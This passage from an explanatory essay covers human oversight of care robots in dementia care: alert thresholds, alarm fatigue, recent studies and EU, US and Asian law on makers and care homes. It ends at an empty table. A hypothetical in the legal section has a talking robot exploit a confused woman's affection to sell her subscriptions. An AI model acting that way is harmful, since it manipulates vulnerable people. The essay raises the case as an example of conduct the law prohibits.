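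Moral agency is also different from moral consideration, which some philosophers think advanced AI may deserve. A baby, for example, deserves a great deal of consideration but isn't morally responsible for its actions. A robot that could deserve blame would probably also have interests of its own, and a care home would then have to consider those interests when deciding how to use and store it.

If such robots existed, humans would no longer be the only ones who could answer for care, but the care provider would still have responsibilities of its own. A nurse is a full moral agent, yet the home that employs her is still responsible for checking her qualifications, training her and not giving her too many patients. It would have the same duties when it used a robot.

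## How human oversight of a care robot works, and where it fails

A carer can oversee a robot much as a care home oversees a new nurse. The home decides which residents the nurse will look after and what she may do without asking, sends help when she calls for it and reads her notes. The carer can choose the robot's patient and purpose, approve the personal material it uses, set limits on what it does, respond to its alerts, stop it and review its records.

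A mistake at one point of oversight can make the other points useless. In the invented case, the home chose a mood detector for Mrs Dunn, who barely spoke, so staff got no alert, had no reason to stop the robot and would have found nothing wrong in its log.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

A carer can approve a robot's action in advance only if she knows roughly what it will be, and can leave it for later review only if a mistake would do little harm in the meantime. Otherwise somebody has to be available while the robot acts. The table applies these rules to four tasks.

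| Task | Before | While it happens | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a song | A carer or relative approves a list | Anyone nearby can stop the music | Staff occasionally look at what the robot played |
| Medication prompt | A nurse approves the schedule and every change; for a risky drug, she approves each prompt | A carer watches the patient swallow the tablet, if mistakes would be dangerous | Staff compare the robot's record with the tablets left |
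| Signs of pain | Staff decide whom to monitor and who will respond | A carer goes to see the patient | A nurse compares the robot's readings with her own assessments |
| Question about dying | The care team approves a short reply and decides who will come | A person takes over the conversation | The team reads what the patient asked and follows it up |

A relative should help with the list of songs, because she may know which one the family played at a funeral. If a song still turns out to be a bad choice, it is easy to stop. Medication prompts follow a schedule, so a nurse can check them beforehand.

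Staff cannot know when a patient will be in pain or ask about dying. They can only decide in advance who will respond, and the robot then has to alert that person. If a patient asks at midnight whether she is dying and a language model gives her a cheerful answer, staff who read the log in the morning will find out too late.

### Approving photographs but not replies

*An Edge–Host–Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise* (Zhao, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets carers shape a conversation without attending it. Relatives or staff use a website to upload photographs and stories and answer questions about the habits of the person in their care and what upsets her. She then picks a photograph on the robot's screen and talks about it. A language model, GPT-4o, composes each reply from her words, the carers' notes and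 pictures of her face. Other software is meant to catch unsafe or overly complicated replies before the robot, a Pepper, says them.

The system is only loosely "caregiver-in-the-loop", because carers approve the material but not the robot's replies. A daughter might upload her parents' wedding photograph without foreseeing that the robot will ask when her father is coming to visit. She can make this less likely by noting that he has died and describing how her mother likes to talk about him.

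Eleven people with dementia each had one session with the robot in assisted living and memory care. Raters judged about nine in ten of its replies relevant to the conversation, but Zhao and colleagues report that some were culturally insensitive or not simple enough. A researcher and a carer stayed in the room throughout, so the study cannot show how well the system works without them. Carers prepared people for the session, interpreted their behaviour and stepped in when necessary, using what they knew about each person's routines and past traumas. The researchers left for future work a way for the robot to hand over to a carer when it detects subtle signs of trouble.

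The system also scores each session automatically. One woman, who had been agitated and resistant beforehand, lost interest after four exchanges. She still scored 100 per cent for looking at the robot or its screen, but zero for talking about the photograph. A carer who saw only the attention score would think the session had gone well.

Carers also need accurate information about where the data go. Zhao and colleagues write that raw sensor data never reach a third-party platform. But they write that the system sends images of the person to a hosted version of GPT-4o, and they list their dependence on a commercial cloud model as a limitation. These statements are hard to reconcile, and a daughter deciding whether to allow the camera would need to know which is right.

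### What a missed reminder means

Reviewing records seems easier for reminders, since a person either responds or doesn't. Lai and Mihailidis (2026), in *Remindful*, tested this in two Canadian-designed home trials of a tablet-based reminder system. The person with dementia taps "Done", "Do Later" or "Not Done", and carers get alerts and reports on their own devices. The system has no robot body, but a prompting robot would produce much the same records.

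In one household, a granddaughter used the system for four weeks while looking after a man, and the household acknowledged 120 of 144 reminders. In the other, a wife used it for eight weeks while looking after her husband, with her brother helping from a distance, and the household acknowledged 252 of 979, about a quarter. Someone who saw only these numbers might conclude that the husband was neglecting himself or getting worse.

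The record listed some tasks as missed that the wife had seen her husband do, and she sometimes corrected it herself. He often did the task after the reminder had disappeared from the screen, or was out at an appointment when it came. A tablet in the bedroom also stopped working, and some reminders came at the wrong time after the clocks changed. The opposite error occurred in the first household, where the man sometimes tapped "Done" without having done anything.

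Lai and Mihailidis conclude that such a system should leave interpretation to carers and make its uncertainty clear. For example, a family could mark the days when nobody was at home, and reports could compare longer periods. This is better than software that reports a decline based on missed taps. But interpretation takes time, and the wife, who was ill herself, said she had no time for the reports. She found the reminders useful mainly because she heard them and went to check on her husband. The relatives who were away from home got more from the alerts, which showed them when to follow something up.

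The system could also upset the person it was meant to help. When a tablet prompted the husband about something he believed he had already done, he became confused about what he had done and felt forced. His wife could see this, but a remote carer would have seen only another missed reminder.

### A robot that finds the pills

A robot could address some of these problems by leading the person to the task. In *Assist-As-Needed*, Gangaraju, Inaparthy and colleagues (2025) programmed a Pepper robot to give only as much help with medicines as the person needs. It would start with a spoken reminder, add gestures if that was not enough, and finally lead the person to the bottle and give step-by-step instructions.

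Their test provides little evidence about whether this would be safe in dementia care. Twelve healthy adults searched a laboratory for an empty pill bottle, and opening the cap counted as success. They found the bottle in about 30 seconds when the robot led them and 92 seconds when they searched for themselves and could ask the robot for advice. Everyone searched without being led first, so practice may explain part of the difference. The comparison also didn't test the main idea, which is that the robot judges how much help each person needs.

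Once the user has found the bottle, the robot tells them to take the prescribed number of pills and asks them to confirm that they have. A carer should not rely on that answer, as the man who tapped "Done" shows. If the wrong dose would be dangerous, the carer would still have to count the tablets or watch the user take them. The buttons for talking to the robot also confused some of the healthy volunteers, which suggests that someone with dementia might need a carer's help to start the conversation.

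### Leaving someone alone with a robot

Two recent projects have put autonomous robots into the homes of people with dementia. In *Co-STAR* (Akinrintoyo and Salomons, 2026), nine people had a robot for a week to lead daily sessions of cognitive stimulation therapy, the mental exercise the researchers had tested with their Misty prototype. Participants completed nearly half of the sessions. The researchers consider this better than is typical when family carers lead the therapy, but relatives often had to help start the robot's sessions and sometimes joined in. The robot may still have saved them the work of preparing and leading the activities.

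The University of New Hampshire's pilots with five families run much longer, for about six months each (Sanborn, 2025, *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing*). The robot uses sensors around the home to decide when to act, and the researchers adapt its instructions to each household. It reminded one man to go for a walk with his wife when the temperature rose above 65°F (18°C). Another family needed an alert when the husband, who was recovering from a broken hip, tried to get out of bed at night.

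A family can set limits on a care robot, as Brian and Brenda Marquis do with the wheeled robot Stretch 4. The Los Angeles Times' *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes* describes a list of the robot's instructions on their wall, covering exercise, meals, medicines and the evening routine. The robot prompts Brian to wash only after he has gone into the bathroom. Anyone in the flat can read the list and notice if the robot does something that isn't on it.

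Brenda used to be afraid to leave her husband, Brian, for long. She can now go shopping or play mahjong because, she says, "Robbie's gonna take care of him." This benefits them both, and Brian says the robot has almost set him free. But when Brenda is out, she can't oversee the robot as she does at home, where she can see whether Brian is eating the lunch it told him to eat. She can help only if an alert reaches her and she can get back in time, or if someone nearby can go instead.

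The evidence that these arrangements work is still thin. In September, UNH (2026) announced that home testing was having a positive effect on participants and carers. *Novel Socially Assistive Robot for Alzheimer's and Dementia Home Care* (Downs, 2026), an undergraduate thesis supervised by one of the project's leaders, reports preliminary results in which carers felt less burdened. The computer scientist Momotaz Begum told Sanborn that the robot was a research prototype maintained by graduate students, so the families had technical help that an ordinary customer might not get. The team plans a larger randomised trial.

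### When carers want to hear from the robot

An autonomous robot has to decide when to call for human help. Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026), in *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection*, interviewed 14 family carers and dementia professionals about disorientation, which is confusion about the time, the place or who people are. A robot might detect disorientation when a person with dementia keeps asking the same question or gets dressed to go out at three in the morning.

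Ten of the 14 participants wanted the robot to involve a carer in some situations, such as when the person was at risk or the robot was unsure what to do. Six wanted a direct notification, and one family carer preferred a phone call because it would sound more urgent. But an alert every time someone was confused would be useless, since some people are confused for most of the day. Seven participants said that whether carers keep using a system depends on how much of it they can tolerate.

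Carers also told the interviewers that they sometimes notice confusion and deliberately do nothing, because correcting the person may only make her angry. So someone who knows the person has to set limits on when a robot speaks, as well as when it calls. One participant said the robot should know whether the person likes "being told or asked".

One professional carer thought a correction might be easier to accept from a computer than from a person. This may be true for some people, but the husband in Lai and Mihailidis's study was upset when a tablet contradicted him. The interviewees were imagining a robot, and none of them had dementia, so their views are a better guide to what carers need than to how patients would react.

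### What alerts cost

In this invented example, a robot system checks each of 40 residents for distress once an hour for 16 hours a day, making 640 checks a day. Residents are in distress at 2 per cent of these checks, or about 13. The system detects 90 per cent of those cases (its sensitivity), but also sends an alert at 10 per cent of the checks where the resident is not distressed (its false-alarm rate).

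- True alerts: 640 × 0.02 × 0.90 = 11.5
- Missed distress: 640 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 1.3
- False alerts: 640 × 0.98 × 0.10 = 62.7

The detector sends staff about 74 alerts a day, of which only about 12 are for real distress. Residents are usually not in distress, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more false alerts than true ones. If a carer spends three minutes on each alert, they take about 3.7 hours a day. Comforting a resident who is in distress would take longer.

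The home could change the threshold, which is how strong the signs of distress must be before the system sends an alert. The table adds two other settings, also invented.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Distress found | Distress missed | False alerts | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 3% | 9.0 | 3.8 | 19 | 1.4 hours |
| Medium | 90% | 10% | 11.5 | 1.3 | 63 | 3.7 hours |
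| Low | 97% | 25% | 12.4 | 0.4 | 157 | 8.5 hours |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium takes about 55 minutes of staff time for each extra episode found. Many homes would think that worthwhile if the resident was in pain and could not call anyone. Lowering it from medium to low takes more than five hours per extra episode. Staff could instead use that time to give every resident two more three-minute visits a day, which would provide some company as well as a chance to notice pain.

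A false alert can still be useful because it brings a carer to the bedside. Some residents would enjoy the visit, but others would be asleep. Setting the alert threshold is therefore a decision about care, and the manager and nurses should make it with the resident's needs in mind. If the manufacturer sets it, nobody who knows the residents has decided how much missed pain is acceptable.

Choosing which residents to monitor can help more than adjusting the detector. Suppose that ten of the 40 residents cannot call for help and account for three-quarters of the distress. If the home monitors only those ten at the medium threshold, staff get about 24 alerts a day, more than a third of them real, and spend a little over an hour on them. The system would miss all distress among the other 30 residents, but they can ring a bell or tell someone.

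### Why people stop checking

The calculation assumes that staff respond to every alert in the same way, but people don't. A distress detector can cause both automation complacency, where staff tend to stop checking a machine that is usually right, and alarm fatigue, where they tend to ignore or put off alarms that are usually false.

At the medium threshold in the example, about 565 checks a day produce no alert, and the resident is in distress at only one or two of them. A carer who visited residents the robot had rated as calm would find about 440 comfortable for each one in distress, so she would soon have good reason to spend her time elsewhere. But this average could hide a resident like Mrs Dunn, for whom the robot is wrong every time.

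The classic evidence on complacency comes from aviation research. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers do flight-simulation tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. Volunteers whose system was consistently reliable missed far more of its failures than those whose system varied in reliability. Volunteers were much better at catching failures when monitoring was their only task, but carers on a shift almost always have other work to do.

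Hospitals provide the best-known evidence on alarm fatigue. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, cited estimates that 85 to 99 per cent of alarm signals needed no clinical action. It had received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents over three and a half years, 80 of them fatal. Alarm fatigue was a common cause, though some incidents happened because staff had turned an alarm off or could not hear it. In the invented care home, about 84 per cent of the alerts are false, just below the hospital range.

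If alerts tire staff, a more sensitive detector can lead to fewer residents getting help. Staff who responded to only six in ten alerts at the medium threshold would reach about seven residents in distress, while staff who responded to every alert at the high threshold would reach nine. A home should therefore measure how often and how quickly staff respond, because the sensitivity on the maker's data sheet doesn't measure how many residents get help.

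None of the robot studies above measured complacency or alarm fatigue, and most were too short for either to develop fully. UC Davis Health (2026) has announced a project based on long-term observation of a socially assistive robot, because the lack of long-term studies in real settings has left care providers with unanswered questions. The project would be a good opportunity to record whether staff check residents less often over time.

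A home can keep some checks that do not depend on the robot. Each day, staff could visit 20 randomly chosen residents after the robot has read them as "calm". If the detector worked as well as in the example, these visits would turn up a missed episode about once every three weeks. If staff found several in the first week, they would know the detector was much worse. A nurse should also regularly assess the residents who cannot report pain, because a random sample could easily leave out the one person whom the detector always misreads.

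### At night

The example covers only 16 hours, and the other eight hours are probably the hardest to staff. Eight of the 14 people interviewed about disorientation said it was a particular problem at night, when there are few staff and no relatives. One said residents "might get from bed to the front door without anyone stopping them." A family carer said nights were the worst and that she could not go on.

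A night-time robot is attractive because it could let a carer sleep. It could gently tell a person who had got up that it was still dark, and the person might go back to bed. One mental health practitioner thought this would be better for everyone, and it could help a family keep someone at home for longer. But if the person doesn't go back to bed, there must be someone the robot can wake.

In the invented care home, eight more hours at the same rates would add 320 checks and about 37 alerts. With two carers on duty, responding would take about 12 per cent of their combined time. By day, with six carers, it would take about 4 per cent. These averages don't show how long an alert may have to wait. However good the detector is, an alert from the other end of the corridor has to wait while both night carers are turning a resident in bed.

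A home that uses robots to justify having fewer staff at night removes the people who would respond to the robots' alerts. It could reasonably set a higher alert threshold at night for residents who can ring a bell. For those who cannot, it needs someone free to respond, or it should continue regular rounds.

### When monitoring turns people against each other

Better alerts can also create conflict, because an older person may not want anyone to receive them. Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, discussed invented cases with 123 older people, paid carers and family carers in 21 focus groups in Britain, France and the Netherlands. In one case, 75-year-old Louis does not let his robot alert his family when he falls. His relatives want to reprogram it to report his falls and to stop him playing online poker.

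There are reasonable arguments for and against keeping Louis's family informed. Louis usually gets up by himself, but after one fall he lay on the floor for some time and developed a bladder infection, and his daughters-in-law had to help look after him. Some participants thought that relatives who do so much for him were entitled to know. Others suspected that relatives who objected to his poker playing were protecting their inheritance. Several wanted Louis's sons to make the decisions, although the daughters-in-law did as much of the caring as the sons.

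The robot either reports Louis's falls or it doesn't, so it cannot be neutral in this argument, and whoever controls its settings decides the outcome. Jenkins and Draper note that designers would like the robot to suit each person, but tailoring it this way would also make it easier for a domineering relative to take control. Forcing Louis to accept the reporting may not make him safer, because he could refuse to have the robot at all.

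The older participants were the most willing to let a robot pass health information to a nurse, although some called this "Big Brother-ish" or unethical. Paid carers realised that the robot could watch them too, and one worried that someone could program it to turn against her. A robot that monitors staff might expose abuse or neglect, but Jenkins and Draper warn that it could also make an older person lose faith in her carer.

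Monitoring is especially awkward for a companion robot, because people may tell it things they would not tell a nurse. Jenkins and Draper think that safety should usually come before companionship. This is right for a fall or chest pain, which a nurse needs to know about, but it does not justify passing on everything a resident says, for example by telling her son-in-law that she dislikes him.

They recommend agreeing in advance on how people will use the robot. The older person could decide who sees the robot's records and whether she must be present. One of the paid carers suggested that a patient and her nurse could look at the printout together, which seemed less invasive than having the robot report on her. Such an agreement is a good idea, but the participants were mostly discussing people who could still make their own decisions. Someone with dementia could put the terms in an advance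 directive and name a person to defend them later.

A person may agree to a reminder and later find it intrusive. One man in the New Hampshire pilots was at first interested in a daily prompt to wear suitable shoes for his walk, but later found it too intrusive because he knew he could manage this himself. He could explain what was wrong, and the researchers were there to listen. When someone can no longer explain, a carer has to judge from her behaviour, as with consent, whether a reminder is intrusive, and change the settings if it is.

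### What a carer needs to be in charge

A carer who oversees a robot needs time, information, authority and skill. The time has to be on the rota. If alerts take 3.7 hours a day, the manager should decide who will respond to them and what that person will stop doing. Otherwise staff will take the time from residents who have not set off an alert. At home, the carer may have no time to spare. The wife who could not read the reports needed someone else to read them, or a system that worked without them.

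A carer also needs to know what the robot detected. "She did not press the button before the reminder disappeared" is more useful than "missed medication" because it leaves room for other explanations. The carer should know whether the maker has tested the detector on people like this resident, and whether anyone has updated the software or changed the detector's threshold since her last shift. She must also be able to tell when the robot is offline. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the robot could not connect reliably to the care facilities' wireless networks, so the researchers had to bring a router. If an alert system loses its connection, staff could assume that nothing is wrong because they receive no alerts.

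The staff member overseeing the robot has authority over it if she can stop it, change its limits and restore a regular check without first persuading her manager. A stop button is not enough if the home has too few staff to manage with the robot off. She should not, however, be able to overrule what a resident has agreed about their own records merely for convenience.

Carers need to know the resident well enough to disagree with the robot's assessment. Both new and experienced carers need to practise recognising pain and fear without the robot's alerts, and to learn its usual errors, such as mistaking silence for calm.

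A manager can test human oversight of the robot with a drill. She could set off an unannounced alert at three in the morning, time how long a carer takes to arrive, and ask them what the alert means, how the resident seems and how to turn the robot off. If nobody comes, or the carer cannot answer, the home should fix the problem before leaving a resident alone with the robot.

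## What the law requires of makers, care providers and carers

A drill like this is voluntary, but from December 2027 some European care homes must by law put trained people with real authority in charge of their robots. Most of the rules that apply to care robots come from laws on medical devices, consumer products or care homes in general. The rules for a particular robot depend largely on what its maker says it is for.

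### When a robot is high-risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) places its heaviest duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" AI systems. A care robot can count as high-risk because it is a medical device or because it recognises emotions.

A product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, monitor, treat or relieve a disease. AI in a medical device is high-risk if an outside organisation must assess the device before sale. Software that monitors the body or informs treatment usually needs this assessment, while most devices in the lowest risk class do not. A device that helps nurses detect patients' pain would probably be high-risk, but a robotic cat sold for companionship would not.

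The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that emotion recognition is on the Act's separate list of high-risk uses. Emotion recognition means inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. According to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would classify a smartwatch that infers feelings from heart rate as high-risk. A robot that infers feelings from a resident's face would presumably be high-risk too.

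Recital 18 of the Act, as reproduced by the data-protection firm DATUREX, excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from what counts as an emotion. It also excludes detecting a frown or a raised voice, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. The robot that classified Mrs Dunn's silent pain as calm would probably count as an emotion recognition system, because calm is an emotional state. A robot that reported only pain could be high-risk as a medical device but not for recognising emotions. A maker might try to avoid both categories by selling a "comfort monitor" without medical claims, though a regulator could look at how the maker actually promotes it.

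None of the high-risk rules apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| AI Act rule | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on exploiting vulnerable people | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
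| High-risk rules for emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

If a maker lawfully sells even one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A private care home could therefore buy a new robot in 2029 that has never met those rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It is unclear whether replacing a robot's language model would count as a significant change, although this could alter everything the robot says.

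### What European makers must build in

Once the rules apply, the maker of a high-risk robot must train and test it on data that represent the people it is for. The maker must also state in the instructions how accurate the robot is and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. If a maker had tested its mood software only on people without dementia, disclosing this in a technical annex would not be enough to comply.

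Article 14, on human oversight, requires the maker to design the robot so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the robot safely. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. This resembles the "meaningful human control" that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed. Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action. It also achieves little unless the care provider does its part, for example by having enough staff on night shifts, which the maker cannot ensure through design.

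Two other duties apply even if the robot is not high-risk. Article 5 prohibits AI that exploits someone's vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, if this materially distorts the person's behaviour and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The prohibition can apply even if the maker did not intend the distortion. A talking robot that played on a confused woman's affection to sell her expensive subscriptions could break this rule. A robotic cat that she mistakes for a live one probably would not, because the mistake alone does her no significant harm.

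Under Article 50, makers must design AI that interacts with people so that users know it is AI. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026. It does not apply if the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. That is a poor test for someone with dementia, though under a recital makers should consider vulnerable users when the system is meant for them. Users must receive the information no later than the first interaction, but a resident with dementia may have forgotten it by the second. Makers should therefore have the system repeat it in a form she can understand, without frightening her or interrupting every conversation.

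Robots that move also pose physical risks. The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027 and will probably cover many mobile robots. It requires makers to consider the psychological stress of interacting with a machine as well as the danger of being hit by it. The EU has decided that AI in machinery will follow this regulation instead of most of the AI Act. The European Commission must add matching AI requirements by 2 August 2028.

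A maker can also follow ISO 13482, an international safety standard for personal care robots. The 2014 edition covers robots that do household tasks, support someone's movements or carry people, but not medical devices. It deals with hazards such as collisions, instability and wrong autonomous decisions. A robot that meets the standard should be less likely to knock a resident over, but that doesn't show its mood readings are accurate.

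### Makers in the United States and East Asia

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has classed PARO, the robotic seal, as a biofeedback device in Class II, the middle of three risk classes for medical devices, since 2009. The FDA exempts some battery-powered biofeedback devices for relaxation from review before sale, so the classification alone does not show that the agency checked whether PARO calms people with dementia. A maker that sells a low-risk robot for companionship or relaxation, without mentioning a disease, can usually avoid the device rules entirely.

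Some American states now regulate AI companions. Since November 2025, New York has required operators to tell users, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues, that they are not talking to a human. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a notice only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the system was human. Neither law would cover a robotic seal that only squeals, but both could cover a talking robot that remembers its user and asks about her feelings.

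People with dementia may need reminding, so New York's rule suits them better than California's. California's rule depends on whether a reasonable person would be misled, and few reasonable people would mistake a tabletop robot for a human. A resident who does make this mistake may therefore have no right to be told that the robot is not human.

China has gone further in regulating human-like AI services, with rules that took effect on 15 July 2026. Its internet regulator's December 2025 draft had a separate article on older users. Providers would have to encourage these users to name an emergency contact, and notify that person if the user's life, health or property was in danger. Providers also could not simulate an older user's relatives. The final rules are binding on makers, but may differ from the draft on these points.

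The draft's ban on simulated relatives would rule out a Chinese equivalent of Livana, the French telephone system that copies a grandson's voice. The ban would protect people who might be deceived, but it would also prevent people who understand that the voice is simulated from choosing such a system. The emergency contact is more clearly useful, but only if the system detects the danger.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI, and to arrange human supervision of "high-impact" AI, which includes AI in medical devices. The Act has no special rule for companion robots.

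### When makers must pay for harm

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that makers put on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by that date. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it is built into a robot or supplied separately. The supplier of a defective language model can therefore be liable alongside the robot's maker. Makers can also be liable for defects that arise after the sale from updates, missing security fixes or continued learning, if these are within their control. This removes some of the uncertainty that worried Matthias, because a company can no longer escape liability just by pointing out that its robot learned the defective behaviour after it was sold.

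A court would ask whether the robot was as safe as people were entitled to expect, given the needs of the group it was intended for. People with advanced dementia need a robot that does not rely on them to correct it. Compensation can cover medically recognised damage to psychological health as well as physical injury. A resident who developed a diagnosable anxiety disorder because of a robot might have a claim, but one who was upset by it for an afternoon probably would not.

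Families rarely have access to a robot's software, so the directive makes it easier for them to prove their case:

- If a claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence and to present it in an understandable form.
- The court must presume a defect if the maker fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules designed to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
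- If the case is still excessively difficult to prove because of its technical complexity, the family may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The maker can rebut these presumptions. It can also usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence would be weak for a mood detector, because researchers have already reported that face-analysis software works worse for people with dementia.

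Swiss law is less settled. According to a guide on Mondaq, a site that publishes lawyers' articles, a robot with built-in software can count as a product, but lawyers dispute whether separately supplied software does. The guide advises companies to agree in advance who is responsible for training, updates and incidents, and to keep tamper-proof logs. These steps would help the companies settle disputes among themselves, but a resident's family might never see the contract.

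Product liability in the United States is mainly state law. A claim can rest on a defective design, a manufacturing fault or a failure to warn, according to a litigator writing on Mondaq about humanoid robots in the home. The litigator thinks design claims fit learning robots badly, because it is hard to identify the "design" of something that changes after sale, and considers failure to warn the most immediately usable ground. One of the litigator's examples is NEO, a home robot that needs a remote operator for 30 to 40 per cent of its work. The operator can see into the buyer's home, which buyers may not realise.

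A failure-to-warn claim would be promising against a maker that knew its mood software was untested on people with dementia. But a warning protects a resident only if someone at the care home reads and acts on it. The litigator also points out that insurers may have written their policies without considering robots that learn, so a maker could owe compensation and have its insurer dispute the claim.

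### Care providers

Under the AI Act, a care home that uses a robot is a "deployer". Article 26 requires the deployer of a high-risk system to follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the robot, suspend its use if it may be dangerous, report serious incidents, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It must tell staff before using the system at work.

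Article 26 is the closest the law comes to requiring that a responsible person have real control. A manager who named a night nurse as the robot's overseer without giving her the authority to switch it off would break this rule. The article's reference to "support" could reasonably include time, but it sets no staffing level or limit on residents per carer, so homes and inspectors will have to argue about what is enough.

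Homes also have a weaker duty to train staff who use AI that is not high-risk. The AI Act originally required them to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy", which includes understanding a system's risks. Since July 2026, they have only had to take measures to support AI literacy, without having to guarantee any particular level. Article 26 still requires competent people to oversee a high-risk robot.

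Because of the change to the machinery rules, Article 26 of the AI Act will not apply to a robot that is high-risk only as machinery. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that correspond to the AI Act's rules for makers, including Article 14, but not to Article 26. A maker could therefore have to build in human oversight while the care home had no duty under the AI Act to provide a competent overseer. General care and workplace law would still apply, as would Article 26 if the robot also recognised emotions.

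The care provider must itself tell people when it uses emotion recognition on them, and it must disclose that a realistic imitation of a real person's voice is artificial. A French home that used Livana would probably have to tell the resident that she was not talking to her grandson. A home that provides public services must also assess the effect on residents' fundamental rights before it first uses an emotion-recognition system.

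The AI Act gives staff some protection from their employer's robots. It prohibits systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety purposes, and Recital 44 mentions therapeutic use. A care home could let a robot infer a resident's mood as part of her therapy, but could not use the same camera to identify carers who seemed frustrated.

If a resident is harmed, her family can sue the home for negligence under national law. They generally have to show that the home failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to get evidence and prove the causal link in such cases, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. A family may therefore find it easier to claim against the maker, even if the care home made the worse decision.

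American nursing homes face similar negligence claims. Those in the federal Medicare and Medicaid programmes must also manage residents' pain in line with professional standards. Buying a robot does not remove that duty, so a home that stopped assessing a resident's pain because the robot's screen showed "calm" would have a poor defence.

In Japan, technology can affect how many staff the law requires. Since 2021, care-insurance rules have allowed some nursing homes to have slightly fewer staff at night if sensors monitor every resident and the home meets other safety conditions. Since 2024, some residential homes that use monitoring technology can employ 0.9 carers, instead of one, for every three residents. These rules cover monitoring equipment and not companion robots, but they partly authorise replacing staff with technology, which critics of care robots fear.

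Human-rights law also protects residents. *Assistive technologies for people with dementia* (Bennett, McDonald and colleagues, 2017) applies the United Nations disability convention to technologies such as robots and tracking devices. Article 12 favours helping people to make their own decisions over making decisions for them. Article 22 protects their privacy wherever they live, so residents of a care home do not give it up in exchange for safety. The convention binds the countries that have ratified it, so a resident with a claim against a private home would usually still need to rely on national law.

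Bennett and colleagues also warn that monitoring can become a new way to restrict people whom care homes once controlled with straps or drugs. They support including decisions about technology in advance care planning, and quote an argument for making those decisions when dementia is diagnosed.

### Nurses, care assistants and relatives

In the UK, the Nursing and Midwifery Council's Code makes nurses professionally accountable for their decisions to delegate tasks. A nurse must choose someone competent who understands the instructions, make sure that person is adequately supervised, and check that the result meets the required standard. In the US, 2019 guidelines from the National Council of State Boards of Nursing and the American Nurses Association allow nurses to delegate tasks but not nursing judgement.

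These rules assume the other party is a person. A care assistant who agrees to record what a resident drinks accepts responsibility for doing it properly, and can say she is too busy or does not know how. A robot can do neither, so a nurse who relies on one is using equipment and keeps her full duty. She can let it remind a resident to drink, but cannot leave it to judge whether the resident can still swallow safely.

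If a nurse's manager installed the robot and reduced the checks, the nurse did not delegate anything, but she still has a duty to respond to what she sees and to report danger. A care assistant usually has no professional licence to lose, but her employer can discipline her. If she negligently harms a resident at work, the employer will normally have to pay compensation.

A relative who uses a robot at home has far fewer legal duties, because the AI Act does not treat people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers. This is sensible, since nobody should expect a teenage carer to keep compliance records, but it also means that the robot may have no professional oversight. If an agency or public service supplies the robot, the family should have a written agreement about who sets it up, answers its alerts and deals with faults.

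### Who people affected by dementia want to make the rules

For *Designing user-centered policy for social robotics*, Dosso, Martin and colleagues (2025) analysed 47 policy documents published between 2010 and April 2021. Forty per cent of the documents discussed who should be liable for harm, and 36 per cent raised the problem of insufficient regulation. The researchers then interviewed 17 people affected by dementia in Canada about who should make policy on these robots. Two had dementia, nine were family carers and six were professionals.

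Participants mainly wanted governments and the health sector to be responsible. They also wanted policymakers to consult users, carers and medical professionals from the start. One carer objected to organisations deciding what is best for patients and then asking them to "rubber stamp" it. A professional opposed letting industry make policy, because companies' motives would be "skewed and biased towards their bottom line".

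All 17 participants raised privacy, and seven raised liability. One carer wanted the law to hold a company accountable for what its robot does, and also wanted regulation to be "as simple as possible". The AI Act is more complicated than that, because its rules for two features of the same robot can start to apply on different dates.

The consultation is a good reason to give governments the final decision, but it cannot show what most people with dementia want, because only two participants had dementia and the researchers excluded people with advanced cognitive impairment. The policy documents also predate robots that run on recent language models. Regulators still need information from makers, since only they know how they tested their software. Regulators can require test results without letting makers decide how much error is acceptable.

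### If a robot mistakes pain for calm

The table shows who might have to pay and explain if a robot in an EU care home classifies a patient in pain as calm, as Mrs Dunn's robot did. It assumes that the maker began selling the model after all the new rules had started to apply.

| | Might have to pay | Might have to explain |
|---|---|---|
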